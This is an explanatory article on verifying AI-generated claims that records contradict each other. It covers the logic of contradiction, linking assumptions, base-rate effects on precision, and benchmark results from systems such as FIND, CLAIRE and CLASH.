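# Verifying an AI's claim that two records contradict each other

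## What it means for two records to contradict each other

A claim of contradiction is a statement that two named records, or two parts of one record, cannot both be true. A record is any stored document or entry that states facts, such as a report, a log, an email, a transcript or a row in a table. Auditors, lawyers and editors have long looked for contradictions by hand, because missing one can lose money or damage a reputation. Large language models, the AI systems that underlie chatbots, can now do this much faster, reading thousands of records and producing a claim every few seconds. A person or program, called the checker, then has to decide whether each claim is right, which may take minutes or hours.

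### Strict and loose definitions

In the strict sense, two statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true. The classic source is Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, which holds that an attribute "cannot at the same time belong and not belong to the same subject" in the same respect. Two records therefore contradict each other only if they describe the same subject, at the same time, and in the same respect. Suppose one clinic note gives a patient's weight as 70 kg and another gives 74 kg. The notes do not conflict if they concern two patients with the same name, if the weights were taken a month apart, or if the patient wore a heavy coat for only one of the weighings.

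The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* adds that the attribute has to be the same, not just the word for it. A person can be a pitcher (on a baseball team) without being a pitcher (a jug for beer). The entry also distinguishes the actual from the potential, since a table can be actually red and potentially not red. A year-end account and the budget that preceded it differ in roughly this way, so their figures can differ without contradiction.

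Statements can exclude each other in two ways. "The invoice is overdue" and "the invoice is not overdue" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. "The invoice is for $400" and "the invoice is for $500" are contraries, so they cannot both be true, but both can be false, since the real amount might be $450. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law of non-contradiction covers both kinds, while the law of excluded middle, which rules out both statements being false, applies only to contradictories. The difference matters here because many conflicts between records concern numbers. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) collected 331 facts that conflict with something else in Wikipedia, and 54.7% of the conflicts were numerical. When two figures conflict, at least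 one is wrong, but a checker who confirms the contradiction still has to find out which figure, if either, is correct.

Researchers on language often use a looser definition. In *Finding contradictions in text* (2008), Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Anna Rafferty and Christopher Manning proposed that two texts contradict each other when they are very unlikely to both be true. This is closer to how people read, and it fits the practice in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text supports, contradicts or leaves open another. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built a set of 570,152 sentence pairs for this task, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They showed workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three sentences about the picture: one definitely true, one that might be true and one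 definitely false. Other workers then relabelled about a tenth of the pairs. In one pair, one sentence described a black race car starting up in front of a crowd and the other described a man driving down a lonely road. All five people who labelled this pair chose "contradiction", although strictly both sentences can be true, since there might be two cars.

Many claims that two passages in real records contradict each other are based on evidence that it would be surprising for both to be true, not that it would be impossible.

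### Linking assumptions

The sentences about the race car and the lonely road contradict each other only if they describe the same scene, which neither sentence states. Bowman and colleagues discuss this problem using a simpler pair, where one sentence reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other reports one sinking in the Atlantic. These sentences contradict each other if there was only one sinking, but not if there may have been two.

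No single rule about when to assume a shared event works in every case. A labeller who never assumes one will find contradictions only between sweeping universal statements. A labeller who always assumes one must accept that a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court contradicts a sentence about somebody eating a sandwich for lunch, because a single event cannot be both. The photo captions avoided this problem by giving every worker one scene to write about. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) reports that annotators also agreed well on more abstract writing, such as government documents, where no picture fixes the scene. That is encouraging, but archive records are harder to judge than captions. A worker in the 2015 study wrote the second sentence while looking at the first, whereas two records often have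 different authors who never saw each other's text and may have been describing different events.

Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*, put the missing premises into a formula. Let T and H be two texts, and let K be a body of background knowledge. T and H may be consistent on their own and still conflict once K joins them:

(K ∧ T) ⊨ ¬H  or  (K ∧ H) ⊨ ¬T

Two texts contradict each other if K together with one of them logically implies that the other is false. Their example is a pair of sentences, one saying that Mozart was born in Salzburg and the other that he was born in Vienna. K has to include that both sentences are about the same Mozart, that a person has only one birthplace, and that one birthplace can't be in both Salzburg and Vienna. If the second sentence says Austria instead of Vienna, there is no conflict, because Salzburg is in Austria.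 There is also no conflict if both sentences are about places Mozart visited, because a person can visit any number of cities.

An unquoted premise of this kind is a linking assumption. Some are so obvious that readers supply them without noticing, so a wrong one is easy to miss.

### The parts of a claim

A claim of contradiction contains a span from each record and a judgment that the two spans are incompatible. A span is a continuous stretch of text with a definite start and end. The judgment rests on linking assumptions, which connect the spans.

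Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025) give a small example of all this in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*. They built a test called FIND from long professional documents, mostly financial, and had financial experts plant an inconsistency in each one. In the example, a sentence gives the certified "free cash" for fiscal year 2023 as $32,813,163, but the table beside it lists $38,813,163 for 2023 under "Free Cash (July 1)". The figures differ in one digit, which makes them $6 million apart.

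Judging incompatibility is trivial here, because one quantity cannot have two values. The linking assumptions take more thought. "Free cash" must mean the same thing in the sentence and in the column heading. Both figures must be certified, although the word "certified" appears only in the sentence. "Fiscal year 2023" must also refer to the same date as the row for 2023, which isn't guaranteed, because where a fiscal year runs from July to June, July 1, 2023 is the first day of fiscal 2024. Most readers would immediately accept all three assumptions, since the sentence and the table are in the same document and the other seven digits match. If the figures had come from two different agencies' reports, a careful checker would want to look up each assumption.

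FIND requires a model to return the spans and a written description of why they clash. The format has no separate place for linking assumptions, so they go into the description or stay unwritten. It allows more than two spans. The free-cash example has five, one in the sentence and four in the table, and five is also about the average in FIND. Some contradictions need more than two. In a school district's enrollment table, the printed total is 5,155, but the five rows above it add up to 5,208. No two of those numbers conflict, so a checker needs all six to see the contradiction.

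FIND's notion of an inconsistency is also wider than contradiction. It includes structural faults, such as a sentence that refers readers to a table on a different subject. Such a fault need not involve two statements of fact that exclude each other.

### Showing a contradiction and showing consistency

Proving that something exists is typically easier than proving that it doesn't. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) makes this point about solutions to mathematical problems, since anyone who finds a solution has proved that one exists. Similarly, two passages can show that an archive contradicts itself, but showing that it never does would require comparing every record with every other, and a thousand records form 499,500 pairs.

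Semnani and colleagues build the difference into a formal definition. They take a corpus C, meaning a whole collection of documents, and an atomic fact f from one of those documents, meaning a short statement that carries a single piece of information and makes sense on its own. Then:

CLID(C, f) = True, if there is some E ⊆ C such that NLI(E, f) = Refutes
CLID(C, f) = False, otherwise

CLID stands for corpus-level inconsistency detection, and "Refutes" is the NLI label for contradiction. E is a set of documents because it may take several together to refute a fact. A checker needs one such set to establish "True", but must show that the corpus contains none to establish "False".

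Ordinary fact-checking is less demanding than looking for inconsistencies, because it treats the corpus as consistent and can stop at the first good piece of evidence. Semnani and colleagues give the example of François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman who received the title of Châtellerault in 1515. A fact-checker who finds support for that date can mark it as true and stop. Someone looking for inconsistencies has to keep reading, and will eventually find a Wikipedia table that dates the title's creation 23 years earlier.

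The "inconsistent" labels in their dataset are therefore stronger than the "consistent" ones, because each is backed by a contradicting document that anyone can read. Annotators labeled a fact "consistent" when they searched for a contradiction and found none, after reading an average of 21 passages per fact. The researchers call this strong verification but accept that they can't prove consistency.

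### Two asymmetries

A real contradiction is hard to find but often easy to confirm. Experts told Lovering and colleagues that checking the tables in one type of financial document for consistency takes four hours on average. Once someone has pointed out the free-cash discrepancy, confirming it means reading one sentence and one row. In preliminary studies of Wikipedia, Semnani and colleagues likewise found that people were generally good at judging a conflict they were shown but struggled to find the page that contained it. The main attraction of using an AI is that it can do the long search and leave a person only the short task of confirming the result.

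A false claim of contradiction is easy to make and can be slow to dismiss. Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini made a similar point in January 2013, now known as Brandolini's law. The blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019) states it as follows: refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The law is a quip, and nobody derived the factor of ten from data, but there is a specific reason for the asymmetry when the claim is about records. To dismiss a false claim, the checker usually has to find a reconciling fact, one that lets both records be true, such as a different date, unit, definition or version. The claim identifies the two spans but not where to look for the reconciling fact, since whoever made the claim did not know of one.

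Ritter and colleagues found two texts that give different birth years for a John Sutherland, 1827 and 1878. One of the years could be a mistake, or the texts could be about a grandfather and grandson with the same name. The two sentences don't contain enough information to tell which. When the researchers labelled thousands of such pairs by hand, they checked the source web pages, Wikipedia and search engines whenever the original sentences left the matter unclear.

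People confuse the two asymmetries because both concern checking a claim, and a checker doesn't know beforehand whether the contradiction is real. The two are also easy to confuse because a claim of contradiction partly resembles a claim of consistency. It cites two passages, which anyone can look up, but it also implies that no fact reconciles them. Nobody can point to the absence of such a fact, so the checker has to search for one and may not find it. The checker can skip the search when the linking assumptions are plain from the page, as with the free cash. Otherwise, the search ends quickly only if a reconciling fact turns up early, and if none does, the checker has to decide when to stop looking.

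Inconsistencies can be hard to verify even for specialists with the document in front of them, which qualifies the remark by Lovering and colleagues that they are often "hard to find but easy to verify". In their study, a model reported inconsistencies beyond the planted ones, and financial experts graded these additional claims as real, not real or unsure. The experts agreed on only 58.8% of the items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They had to deliberate together to settle the rest. Some of the claims were real and some were false.

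### Precision, recall and base rate

Precision is the share of a system's claimed contradictions that are real. The rest are false alarms, and the more of them there are, the more time a checker spends dismissing them. Recall is the share of the real contradictions that the system finds. A system that reports only the most blatant conflicts may have high precision and low recall, while one that reports every difference in wording will have low precision and high recall.

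Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of real contradictions among all the pairs that could be compared. Suppose a detector catches 80% of real contradictions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless pairs. If half of 10,000 pairs are real contradictions, it makes 4,000 correct claims and 250 false alarms, for a precision of 94%. If only 1.2% are real contradictions, it makes 96 correct claims and 494 false alarms, and its precision falls to 16%.

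The figure of 1.2% comes from Ritter and colleagues, who found 110 genuine contradictions among 8,844 pairs of statements drawn from the web. Every pair looked contradictory because its statements gave different answers to what seemed to be the same question, so the rate among arbitrary pairs would be lower. Their detector, which is modest by current standards, reached 92% precision at 51% recall on an artificial set in which half the pairs were genuine contradictions. On the natural mix, it reached only 62% precision at 19% recall.

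Base rates are comparable only when they count the same thing. Semnani and colleagues counted facts instead of pairs. They drew 700 facts at random from Wikipedia, their system flagged 44 of them as possibly inconsistent, and people confirmed 23. The system's precision was therefore 52%, and an estimated 3.3% of Wikipedia facts conflict with something else in the encyclopedia. The true share may be higher, because nobody knows how many conflicts the system missed among the other 656 facts. Recall is hard to measure because it requires a count of all the real contradictions, including those that no one has found. FIND avoids this problem by planting errors in known places, but its recall figures may not carry over to natural errors.

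## How an AI finds contradictions, and how often it is right

AI systems look for contradictions in two main ways. In whole-document prompting, a language model is given a complete document and asked to list every inconsistency. This needs almost no preparation, but the text must fit into the model's input. A pipeline splits the records into short statements, retrieves statements on related subjects, and has an NLI model or a language model judge whether they conflict. It can cover a much larger archive, but it can't detect a contradiction if it fails to retrieve the conflicting statements together.

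### Whole-document prompting

FIND, the collection of professional documents with planted errors, tests whole-document prompting. Lovering and colleagues ran eleven models on its 375 test documents, which have a median length of about 60 pages, or 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Each planted error took an average of two hours to create, annotate and review.

Each model could list any number of inconsistencies, because a model limited to one might have reported a real error that was already in the document instead of the planted one. GPT-4.1 then checked each list for the planted error. On a sample of 200 responses, its verdicts matched human verdicts almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.96.

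The best model, GPT-5, found 64% of the planted errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61%. Both models date from 2025. Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), a post from the S&P Global subsidiary that built FIND, adds scores for two newer models. GPT-5.5 found 76%, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini found 67%, slightly more than the full-sized GPT-5. The share of planted errors found varied a lot between types of document:

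| Document type | Mean length (tokens) | GPT-5 (2025) | GPT-5.5 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US labor statistics reports | 10,000 | 87% | 92% |
| Reports on pending bond deals | 12,000 | 67% | 83% |
| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 73% | 84% |
| Nonfiction books | 109,000 | 52% | 63% |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% | 60% |
| All | 63,000 | 64% | 76% |

Recall is generally lower on longer documents. For the two best models of 2025, it fell by about 2.6 points for every additional 10,000 tokens, after controlling for document source and error type. The models had room left in their answers, so they must have overlooked the errors they didn't report. Even GPT-5.5 misses four in ten errors in bond disclosures.

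GPT-5 also reported many inconsistencies that nobody had planted. Financial experts graded these extra claims for 25 documents of each type and judged 52.5% to be real on average, ranging from 42.4% for company filings to 65.7% for bond disclosures. Another 14% were not strictly inconsistencies but still pointed to something useful, such as an ambiguous passage. For research papers in computational linguistics, two of the researchers graded the extra claims themselves and judged about 70% to be real.

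These precision figures are less certain than they look. The financial experts often disagreed at first and reached the 52.5% through deliberation, so another panel might have arrived at a different figure. The researchers who graded the computational linguistics papers agreed only slightly more often, on 67.8% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.38.

Recall also looks worse on errors that arose naturally. The researchers collected 45 financial reports in which analysts had found real mistakes, mostly in long tables where an inconsistency involved 19 spans on average. The best models found between 7% and 11% of these mistakes. GPT-5 found the known error in 12 of 25 papers whose authors had corrected an inconsistency in a later version. Both samples contain only errors that a person eventually noticed, so they may not represent natural errors in general.

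Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of AI-assisted peer review, people examined 50 contradictions that GPT-4.1 had written for a benchmark and judged that 34% did not flow naturally within the surrounding text. A sentence that reads oddly may attract attention regardless of the contradiction. FIND's experts wrote their errors by hand, which should help, but they tended to put them early in the document. The relevant passages are, on average, 30% of the way through.

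### CLAIRE, a pipeline for Wikipedia

Whole-document prompting can't find a conflict between two documents that are never in the same prompt. Semnani and colleagues built CLAIRE to look for such conflicts across Wikipedia. It starts with an atomic fact, such as the statement in Oscar Niemeyer's article that his colleague, the architect Lúcio Costa, was 29 in 1936. It then searches the rest of the encyclopedia. Costa's own article gives his birth date as February 27, 1902, which would make him 34.

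The search uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. Passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. A language model then reorders the results by relevance. CLAIRE alternates between searching and judging for up to ten steps, retrieving 15 passages per search, so a detail in one passage can prompt a new search. For instance, an article on Costa's career could confirm that both passages concern the same architect.

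CLAIRE can take two further actions along the way:

- **Clarify** separates people or things with similar names. It retrieves more text about each one and summarizes how they differ. Wikipedia gives 1859 as the birth year of one Jonathan Browning and 1805 as that of another. The elder was a gunsmith and the younger was his son, so the two dates don't conflict.
- **Explain** produces a short account of an unfamiliar concept, such as the tie-break rules in tennis. The account comes from the language model's own knowledge and not from retrieved text, so it can introduce a false linking assumption.

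At the end, CLAIRE gives the fact a score from 0 (consistent) to 1 (inconsistent), along with the evidence. Semnani and colleagues chose a score over a yes or no because they found that language models alone did not verify inconsistencies reliably. A person with limited time can start with the facts that score highest.

A standard measure of such a ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen inconsistent fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one. Random scores give 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The researchers measured it on WikiCollide, a dataset of 955 Wikipedia facts that people had labeled, 34.7% of them as inconsistent. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, CLAIRE reached 75.1% on the test half.

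Simpler pipelines did nearly as well. One retrieved 20 passages and had the same model judge them all in a single call, which gave an AUROC of 73.0%. Another judged each passage separately and flagged the fact if any passage refuted it, which gave 72.2%. CLAIRE's added complexity therefore raised AUROC by about two points. CLAIRE's accuracy was 69.3%, while a system that called every fact consistent would have scored 59.0%.

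WikiCollide is harder than a random sample of Wikipedia would be, because many of its "consistent" facts are ones that a simpler system had wrongly flagged. A permissive detector selected the 1,880 most suspicious facts from a pool of 89,300, and annotators then removed badly extracted facts and labeled the rest. However, the annotators saw CLAIRE's findings before choosing labels, which may have biased the labels in CLAIRE's favor.

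Models with similar accuracy can differ in how well they rank claims for checking. On the validation half of WikiCollide, CLAIRE had almost the same accuracy with GPT-4o (76.5%) as with OpenAI's o3-mini (76.3%), but its AUROC, which measures ranking, was 80.9% with GPT-4o and 68.1% with o3-mini. Most of o3-mini's scores were close to 0 or 1, so they were little help in deciding which claims to read first.

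When CLAIRE raised a false alarm, the context usually explained the apparent contradiction. All the systems confused different people or things with the same name. CLAIRE also flagged rounded figures, facts about different periods, and a Japanese album title that appeared elsewhere in English. It sometimes treated two people's differing beliefs as a contradiction, although "Alice believes the Earth is flat" and "Bob believes the Earth is round" can both be true.

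### Choosing which pairs to compare

CLAIRE takes one fact at a time and searches for statements that contradict it. A system that has to find every conflict in a collection needs a way to avoid comparing every statement with every other. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a filter for this, used in a system that summarizes several news articles at once.

A language model first extracts short claims from each article, along with the words that support them. The system merges claims that mean the same thing into clusters. It then selects candidate pairs that come from different clusters but have similar embeddings, such as "30 killed" and "47 killed", and pairs that share a named person, place or organization, or a number. An NLI model checks only these pairs and marks a conflict when it finds a contradiction in either direction with a confidence above 0.7.

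In Guan's test on 245 news stories, run with Claude Opus 4.8 in mid-2026, the summaries presented 61% of the known conflicts between sources. A language model that summarized the same articles directly presented 18%, and typically reported a single consensus value. The 61% is a strict measure of recall, because a conflict counted only if the summary stated both sides and attributed each to an article that asserted it. Some of the missing conflicts may have passed the filter and been lost at a later step.

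One of Guan's examples shows how an NLI model's confidence can mislead. In one article about a recalled medicine, the company attributes an impurity to a solvent supplier. In another, investigators trace the impurity to the company's Ohio plant. The system marked the two articles as contradictory with a confidence of 0.91. But both could be accurate, because the plant might have used a contaminated solvent, and because an article can correctly report a company's statement even if the statement is false.

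### The base-rate calculation

A large archive contains so many pairs that a very small error rate produces a great many false alarms. Suppose an archive of 1,000 records, and so 499,500 pairs, contains 50 contradictory pairs. A system examines every pair. It has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless pairs. It then makes:

- 0.90 × 50 = 45 true claims
- 0.001 × 499,450 ≈ 499 false claims

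Its precision is 45 out of 544, or about 8%. A checker would dismiss eleven false alarms for each contradiction confirmed. In general, with recall r, base rate b and false-alarm rate f:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Here b is about 0.0001, or one pair in 10,000. For half of its claims to be right, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless pairs. For 90% to be right, the limit would be about one in 100,000.

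The problem gets worse as the archive grows. Ten thousand records make almost 50 million pairs. If contradictions grow in proportion to records, there would be 500 of them. The same system would make 450 true claims and about 50,000 false ones, so its precision would fall below 1%.

Scores from balanced tests don't show this. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes RAD-LINTER, a model that checks X-ray reports for inconsistencies. On a test of 524 items, half of them inconsistent, it flagged 97.7% of the inconsistent items and 0.6% of the consistent ones, which gives a precision above 99%. A system with the same rates, applied to every pair in the archive of 1,000 records, would make 49 true claims and about 3,000 false ones, for a precision of 1.6%.

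The same formula, applied to facts instead of pairs, helps explain why only about half of CLAIRE's flags on the random sample of Wikipedia facts were right. Its false-alarm rate was about 3%, roughly the same as the share of facts it correctly flagged. That rate would be poor for individual pairs but is respectable for a system that checks each fact against an entire encyclopedia. The sample is small, and Semnani and colleagues give a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0% for the share of inconsistent facts.

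### How a pipeline reduces false alarms

The calculation treats all harmless pairs as equally likely to cause a false alarm, but most pairs in an archive consist of records about unrelated subjects. A sensible judge would almost never flag a carpet invoice and a parking memo as contradictory. False alarms come mainly from pairs that are about the same subject and differ in an acceptable way. Filtering out the unrelated pairs saves a lot of computing, but it improves precision only if the judge would have flagged some of them.

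Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, give figures for each stage of such a pipeline. They worked with organizational policies, so their contradictions are between rules and not between statements of fact. Two clauses contradict each other if some situation falls under both and no course of action satisfies both. The researchers planted 100 contradictions in the personnel policies of a local government. The policies contained 1,755 clauses, which make about 1.5 million pairs. The pipeline narrowed these down as follows:

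1. A language model wrote a one-sentence summary for each clause to say what the clause does and whom it covers. "The supervisor shall approve all requests", for example, could refer to vacation or to overtime.
2. The system retrieved the 25 most promising partners for each clause. To help with this, a model wrote a hypothetical statement that would contradict the clause, and the system favored clauses that resembled that statement. About 31,000 pairs remained, or 2% of the total.
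3. GPT-5 mini screened these pairs and kept anything that might be a contradiction. This left 490 candidates, including 92 of the planted contradictions.
4. GPT-5.1 examined each candidate again, this time with the five clauses before and after each half of the pair. It confirmed 76 of the planted contradictions and made five false claims.

The pipeline had a precision of 93.8% and a recall of 76%. It raised five false alarms among 1.5 million pairs, or about three in a million, far below the 0.1% in the calculation above. On a set of university regulations with 50 planted contradictions, the same pipeline found 43 and made six false claims.

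Much of the precision came from showing the model the surrounding clauses. When GPT-5.1 judged the government candidates without them, it confirmed 81 planted contradictions but made 29 false claims. The surrounding clauses often contained the reconciling fact, because policies often state a general rule in one sentence and an exception in the next. Without the exception, the rule can appear to conflict with another policy.

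When Sami and colleagues also gave the judging model tools to look up further evidence, its F1 score on the government policies fell from 0.84 to 0.69. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are.) The researchers suggest that the wider search brought in unrelated material, which the model used to explain away real conflicts. CLAIRE's repeated searches, by contrast, helped slightly, perhaps because the context that settles a conflict between policies tends to be near the conflicting passages, while on Wikipedia it may be in another article.

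The 93.8% precision calls for some caution because planted contradictions made up a much larger share of the pairs than natural ones probably would. The researchers also didn't count a pair as a false alarm if a planted clause matched a clause other than its intended partner. The 490 candidates at the screening stage included 184 such pairs, and a stricter count might give a lower precision.

### Results on unaltered documents

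Sami and colleagues also ran the pipeline on 27 volumes of US Department of Defense personnel policy, which had no planted contradictions. A vote among four models and a manual review reduced 30 candidate contradictions to two, or 7%. One volume gives people on a re-employment list priority over military spouses in hiring, while another requires selecting the spouse if he or she is among the best qualified. The university regulations contained three more contradictions.

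Not all five are equally clear. One university regulation requires employees to be in "pay status" to receive any pay increase, but also promises those who return from unpaid leave the mandatory increases granted while they were away. Someone who has returned is presumably back in pay status, so an employer could perhaps follow both rules. Even after a manual check against the source documents, a second checker might disagree.

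Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, also searched a real document for contradictions: the OpenAI Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. They extracted 405 rules and sorted them by topic and level of authority into 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules. They then had a language model examine one group at a time, instead of judging all of the more than 80,000 possible pairs.

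Their system may report a contradiction only if it can describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response satisfies both, and show that the surrounding text does not resolve the conflict. For example, a user submits code with a syntax error and asks for explanatory comments in a reply that contains only code. One rule forbids changes the user didn't ask for, and another requires code that runs.

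The system made 13 claims, and the researchers confirmed five, for a precision of 38.5%. This was the highest of the six methods they compared. With only 13 claims, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 18% to 65%. The system's recall is unknown.

Conflicts between documents are harder to detect than conflicts within one. On the government policies, the models that Sami and colleagues tested found 82% to 94% of the planted contradictions within a single policy but only 55% to 59% of those between two policies. Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025), in *LegalWiz*, found a similar gap in precision. They generated 50 legal documents for a fictional aerospace company, planted contradictions in them, and compared three detectors:

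| Detector | Precision within a document | Precision across documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NLI model | 37% | 16% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 74% | 32% |
| Both combined | 90% | 66% |

The combined detector weights each model's answer by that model's confidence, so when the two disagree, it effectively accepts the more confident model's answer. Even this detector makes mistakes that a careful reader would avoid. In one document, summaries go out automatically once someone submits them. In another passage, two people must approve each summary before submission. The detector flagged a contradiction, but both statements can be true because the approval comes before the submission.

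### Which design works better

The evidence on the two designs is mixed, partly because researchers have tested them on different tasks. Sami and colleagues tested whole-document prompting on individual policies with Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick. Recall exceeded 90%, but precision stayed below 14%, with seven or eight false alarms for each correct claim. Their pipeline did far better on the same contradictions.

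GPT-5's precision of 52.5% on FIND is much higher than 14%, although it also came from whole-document prompting. GPT-5 may be better at the task, but the two studies also counted false claims differently. FIND's experts graded each extra claim on its merits, while Sami and colleagues generally counted a claim as false if it did not match a planted contradiction, even if the model had found a genuine contradiction already in the documents.

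Splitting short texts into separate facts can hurt performance. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 a news article and a summary of it, and asked for every inconsistency, including any detail in the summary that the article did not support. This task is wider than finding contradictions. Models that reasoned step by step about the whole text had an average F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.55 for a pipeline that split the summary into atomic facts and checked each one. The best single result was an F1 of 0.67, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole text, with precision and recall both close to two thirds.

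A newer model can still benefit from a pipeline. *MARQ* (2026) reports on the related task of finding defects in engineering requirements. Claude Opus 5 alone found a median of 63% of the defects with a precision of 50%. The same model found 83% with a precision of 76% inside a structured system with built-in engineering knowledge. Both figures rose, so the system was not simply reporting more or fewer defects.

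### Asking for more claims

A prompt's wording can shift the balance between precision and recall. Peisakhovsky and colleagues compared a prompt that asked whether a summary contained any error with one that asked for a list of all errors. The yes-or-no question gave higher precision but missed more of the faulty summaries. In another experiment, every summary contained errors. Telling GPT-4o this raised its recall from 51% to 55% but lowered its precision from 77% to 70%. A prompt that presupposes contradictions will tend to produce more claims of contradiction, including false ones.

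Low precision can be acceptable if people review every claim. Peisakhovsky and colleagues built their test from an existing dataset of summaries. Human annotators had already described the errors in these summaries, which came to 1,627 after some cleaning. The researchers then prompted a language model to report anything suspicious and reviewed its suggestions themselves, which raised the total by 31% to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the original annotators had considered free of errors, 128 contained at least one.

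The reviewers removed 181 examples from the dataset because they couldn't decide whether the model had found a real error. When two people independently reviewed 150 examples, they agreed on 88%, with a kappa of 0.73. They agreed much more closely than FIND's financial experts did, perhaps because they only had to compare a short summary with one article.

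## The steps of checking one claim

A checker can work through a claim of contradiction in a fixed order, starting with the quickest tests and stopping if the claim fails one. The checker first checks that both passages exist. The next step is to read the text around them to see whether they concern the same subject and time, use the same definition, and state something each author asserts. Finally, the checker judges whether both statements could be true and, if not, whether the conflict matters.

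The whole process can be slow. For *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024), annotators checked 261 tags that Wikipedia editors had added to articles to warn of an inconsistency. They read the article and the editor's comment and, if necessary, the edit history and the article's discussion page. They confirmed 130 of the tags. Each tag took about 30 minutes on average, including time spent writing up the contradictions and composing questions about them.

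Checking a claim mostly means searching for a fact that would reconcile the two records, and the type of conflict suggests where to look. Semnani and colleagues sorted the 331 inconsistent facts in WikiCollide into the types below. The last column gives examples of facts that could reconcile records that seem to conflict in each way.

| Type of inconsistency | Share in WikiCollide | Possible reconciling fact |
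| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers that differ by one | 23.0% | Rounding, or a different way of counting years |
| Numbers that differ by more | 31.7% | A different unit, date or scope |
| Logical conflict | 17.5% | An exception stated nearby |
| Definition | 10.6% | Two meanings of one term |
| Dates and sequences of events | 7.9% | Two separate events |
| Named people, places or organizations | 6.0% | Two things with the same name |
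| Category | 2.1% | Something that belongs to both categories |
| Location | 1.2% | One place inside the other |

### Confirming the passages

The checker first finds both passages and checks that they support what the claim attributes to them. A program can search for a verbatim quotation, but many claims use paraphrases. Semnani and colleagues report that when annotators compared WikiCollide's 1,880 candidate facts with the Wikipedia paragraphs GPT-4o had extracted them from, only 955 passed this check. The failure rate was probably this high because the candidates were the most suspicious facts, and garbled facts are more likely to look suspicious.

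Suppose a paragraph says that a bridge was due to open in 1932, and an AI extracts the fact that it opened in 1932. A second record dates the opening to 1934. That date contradicts the extracted fact but not the paragraph, so the checker can dismiss the claim of a contradiction after reading one sentence of the original.

### Reading the surroundings

Two sentences can seem to conflict when an exception, heading or footnote is left out. Xie and colleagues found many such cases when they compared their system with simpler ways of searching the OpenAI Model Spec. Two of the simpler methods gave a model the full document and produced 9 and 16 claims of contradiction, all wrong. Often the model had identified a tension between two passages but missed a nearby exception. One false claim was that a permission to transform content contradicts rules prohibiting certain content, but the permission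 explicitly applies even when the result would otherwise be restricted.

A third method gave a model the same groups of rules that the researchers' own system used and simply asked it to report inconsistencies. Three of the model's 221 claims were right.

The checker reads the sentences before and after each passage, the section heading, and any definitions or exceptions elsewhere in the document. For a table, the column titles and footnotes matter most. A sentence that gives revenue as $4.2 million agrees with a table entry of 4,200 if the table is in thousands of dollars.

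### The same person or thing

Two records may use similar names for different things. When Lovering and colleagues ran two models on a draft of their own paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged that Project Gutenberg books were labelled "PG" in some tables and "PGS" in others. The average book had 109,000 tokens under one label and 146,000 under the other. The labels referred to two different sets of books. "PGS" stood for "Project Gutenberg Seen", because models might have seen those books in training. The draft didn't define the abbreviation, so an outside checker would have had to ask the researchers.

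Record linkage is the study of how to decide whether two entries describe the same person. Hospitals and statistical agencies use it to combine files that share no identification number. The standard method, which Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in 1969, compares entries field by field. For each field, m is the probability that two entries agree if they describe the same person, and u is the probability that they agree if they describe different people. Agreement multiplies the odds of a match by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u). Pairs with high odds count as matches, pairs with low odds as non-matches, and a person examines those in between.

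Here is an example with invented numbers. Before any comparison, the odds that two entries describe the same person are 1 to 10,000.

- The full names agree (m = 0.9, u = 0.001). This multiplies the odds by 900, and the probability of a match rises to 8%.
- The home towns agree (m = 0.8, u = 0.01). This multiplies the odds by 80, and the probability rises to 88%.
- The birth years differ (m = 0.95, u = 0.02). This multiplies the odds by about 0.05, and the probability falls to 27%.

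The difference in birth years is evidence that the records describe two people, as is a difference in any field that rarely changes and that clerks rarely get wrong. An AI that stopped after the first two fields might instead assume a single person and report the birth years as a contradiction.

Multiplying is also valid only if the fields are independent, which they aren't within families. Relatives often share a surname and a town, so the method can overstate the chance that a grandfather and grandson are one man. The checker therefore needs details that relatives don't share, such as an identification number, an occupation or the name of a spouse.

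### The same time and version

Splitting a text into atomic facts can remove the dates that show two records describe different times. For example, "the town had 9,000 inhabitants" may come from a paragraph about 1950. Without that date, it would seem to contradict a present-day figure of 14,000 until someone read the original paragraph.

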